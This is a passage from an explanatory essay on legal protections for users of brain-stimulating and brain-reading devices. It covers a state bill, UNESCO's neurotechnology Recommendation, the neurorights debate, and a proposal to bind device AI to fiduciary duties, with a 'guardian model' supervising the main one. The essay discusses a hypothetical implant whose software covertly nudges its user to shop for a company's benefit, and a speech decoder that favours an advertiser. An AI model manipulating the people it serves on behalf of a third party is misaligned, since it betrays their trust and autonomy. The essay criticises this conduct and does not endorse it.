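However, the draft's definition of a bypass left out magnetic and ultrasonic stimulation. More seriously, the rule applied only to a "brain-computer interface", which the bill defined as a device that lets its user interact with a computer by brain activity alone. That definition describes an interface that reads the brain, so the maker of a device that only stimulates the brain could have argued that the rule didn't apply. The state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council must recommend definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027, so legislators may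 return to the subject.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. It covers both devices that record from the nervous system and devices that stimulate it. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency, and for tighter regulation of products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity.

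The shopping implant would clearly violate these principles. But a UNESCO recommendation isn't binding, so a user couldn't sue under it, and governments have to decide how to turn it into law.

### New rights or old ones

Some scholars think new statutes would not be enough. In *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, the last of which would protect people from unwanted changes to their identity. Yuste has campaigned for a similar list, and such proposals are now commonly called "neurorights". Supporters argue that the existing human rights treaties were written before devices could decode or alter brain activity, and that explicit rights would give courts and legislators something clear to apply.

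Bublitz, whose distinction between direct and indirect influence is challenged by BrainNet, thinks creating new neurorights is a mistake. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, an interview with the Catalan university UOC, he points out that international law already protects freedom of thought and that the EU and the Americas recognise mental integrity. He argues that inventing new rights suggests the existing ones are inadequate, and that the replacements might turn out weaker. He wants courts and UN bodies to interpret the existing rights so that they cover neurotechnology.

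He would still ban interventions in people's minds without their consent, except in extraordinary circumstances, and he suggests that governments might need new criminal offences and perhaps a moratorium on non-medical brain implants. He admits that persuasion is hard to separate from undue influence. To tell them apart, he would look at how much the person knows and controls, whether the influence bypasses her reasoning, and what it is for. The shopping implant would be undue influence by all of these criteria. Ienca, Andorno and Yuste could accept nearly all of this, which means that much of their dispute with him is about legal strategy.

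The best argument for Bublitz's strategy is that freedom of thought is already an absolute right in international law, so governments can't weigh it against other interests as they can with privacy. The strategy's main weakness is that courts have rarely had to decide what this right forbids, and he concedes that suitable cases may take years to reach them. Chile's Supreme Court ruled on brain data less than two years after the amendment, which favours new provisions, although ordinary privacy law might also have handled Girardi's complaint about stored data. Neither approach would bind companies directly, because human rights law binds governments, which would still have to write rules for companies.

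Rainey rejects both the new rights and much of the case for enforcing mental integrity through legal claims. He argues that a legal claim requires someone else to have a matching duty, and he can't find a sensible duty to preserve another person's mental integrity. People mislead each other by accident all the time, and the law can't require everyone to correct everyone else's mistakes. He thinks careful use and revision of data law would be enough, because devices depend on brain data to make predictions and would use it to guide any stimulation.

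His argument shows why a right against every unwanted change of mind would be unworkable, but a narrower duty not to stimulate someone's brain without permission is as easy to understand as a duty not to hit her. Rainey notes that the right to bodily integrity already covers interference with the brain. That right protects a person from an operation she never agreed to, but it protects her less clearly if she agrees to an implant and its maker later changes the purpose of the stimulation. Data law is well suited to devices that read the brain, but it does not cover a stimulator that uses no data.

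### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a different model, based on the duties that doctors and lawyers owe the people who depend on them. The law calls such a person a fiduciary and holds her to a stricter standard than an ordinary business partner, because her client can't easily check her work. Users of neural devices are just as unable to check the software, they argue, and it may act within milliseconds. Privacy law limits who sees the data but doesn't prevent hidden nudges. They therefore want AI in these devices to follow three fiduciary duties:

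- Loyalty means not putting the company's or anyone else's interests above the user's, and telling her about conflicts.
- Care means testing and monitoring the system, including its long-term effects, and supporting her ability to make informed decisions.
- Confidentiality means exposing as little of her brain data as possible and sharing it only with her informed consent.

They would build these duties into the software with a "guardian model" that supervises the main one. Suppose a paralysed user's brain shows signs of preparing to reach for a cup before she is aware of deciding to. The guardian would let the system become more sensitive, so that the robotic arm responded faster once she decided, but it wouldn't let the arm move on the early signal alone. The system would also check periodically whether its predictions matched what she chose to do, and recalibrate if they didn't.

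The duty of loyalty deals with the shopping implant better than Article 5 does, because the company breaches it by using the implant for the shop's benefit, whether the user lost 40 euros or nothing. The duty covers reading as well as writing, since a speech decoder that favoured an advertiser's products would also breach it.

Loyalty is harder to apply when the user's interests conflict with each other. The man who asked Matthis Synofzik for a little more current wanted to be happier, but Synofzik thought refusing was in the man's interest. A loyal device would have to make the same choice without being able to discuss it with him. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' duty of care includes respect for autonomy, but that doesn't determine how much weight a controller should give to a wish it may have helped cause.

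The law would also be hard to enforce. Software can't be sued, so the duties would have to fall on the company that builds and updates it, and that company would also build the guardian. A patient who distrusts her doctor can ask another doctor for a second opinion. An implant's owner could do the same only if someone independent had access to a complete record of what the device detected, when it stimulated and who changed its settings.
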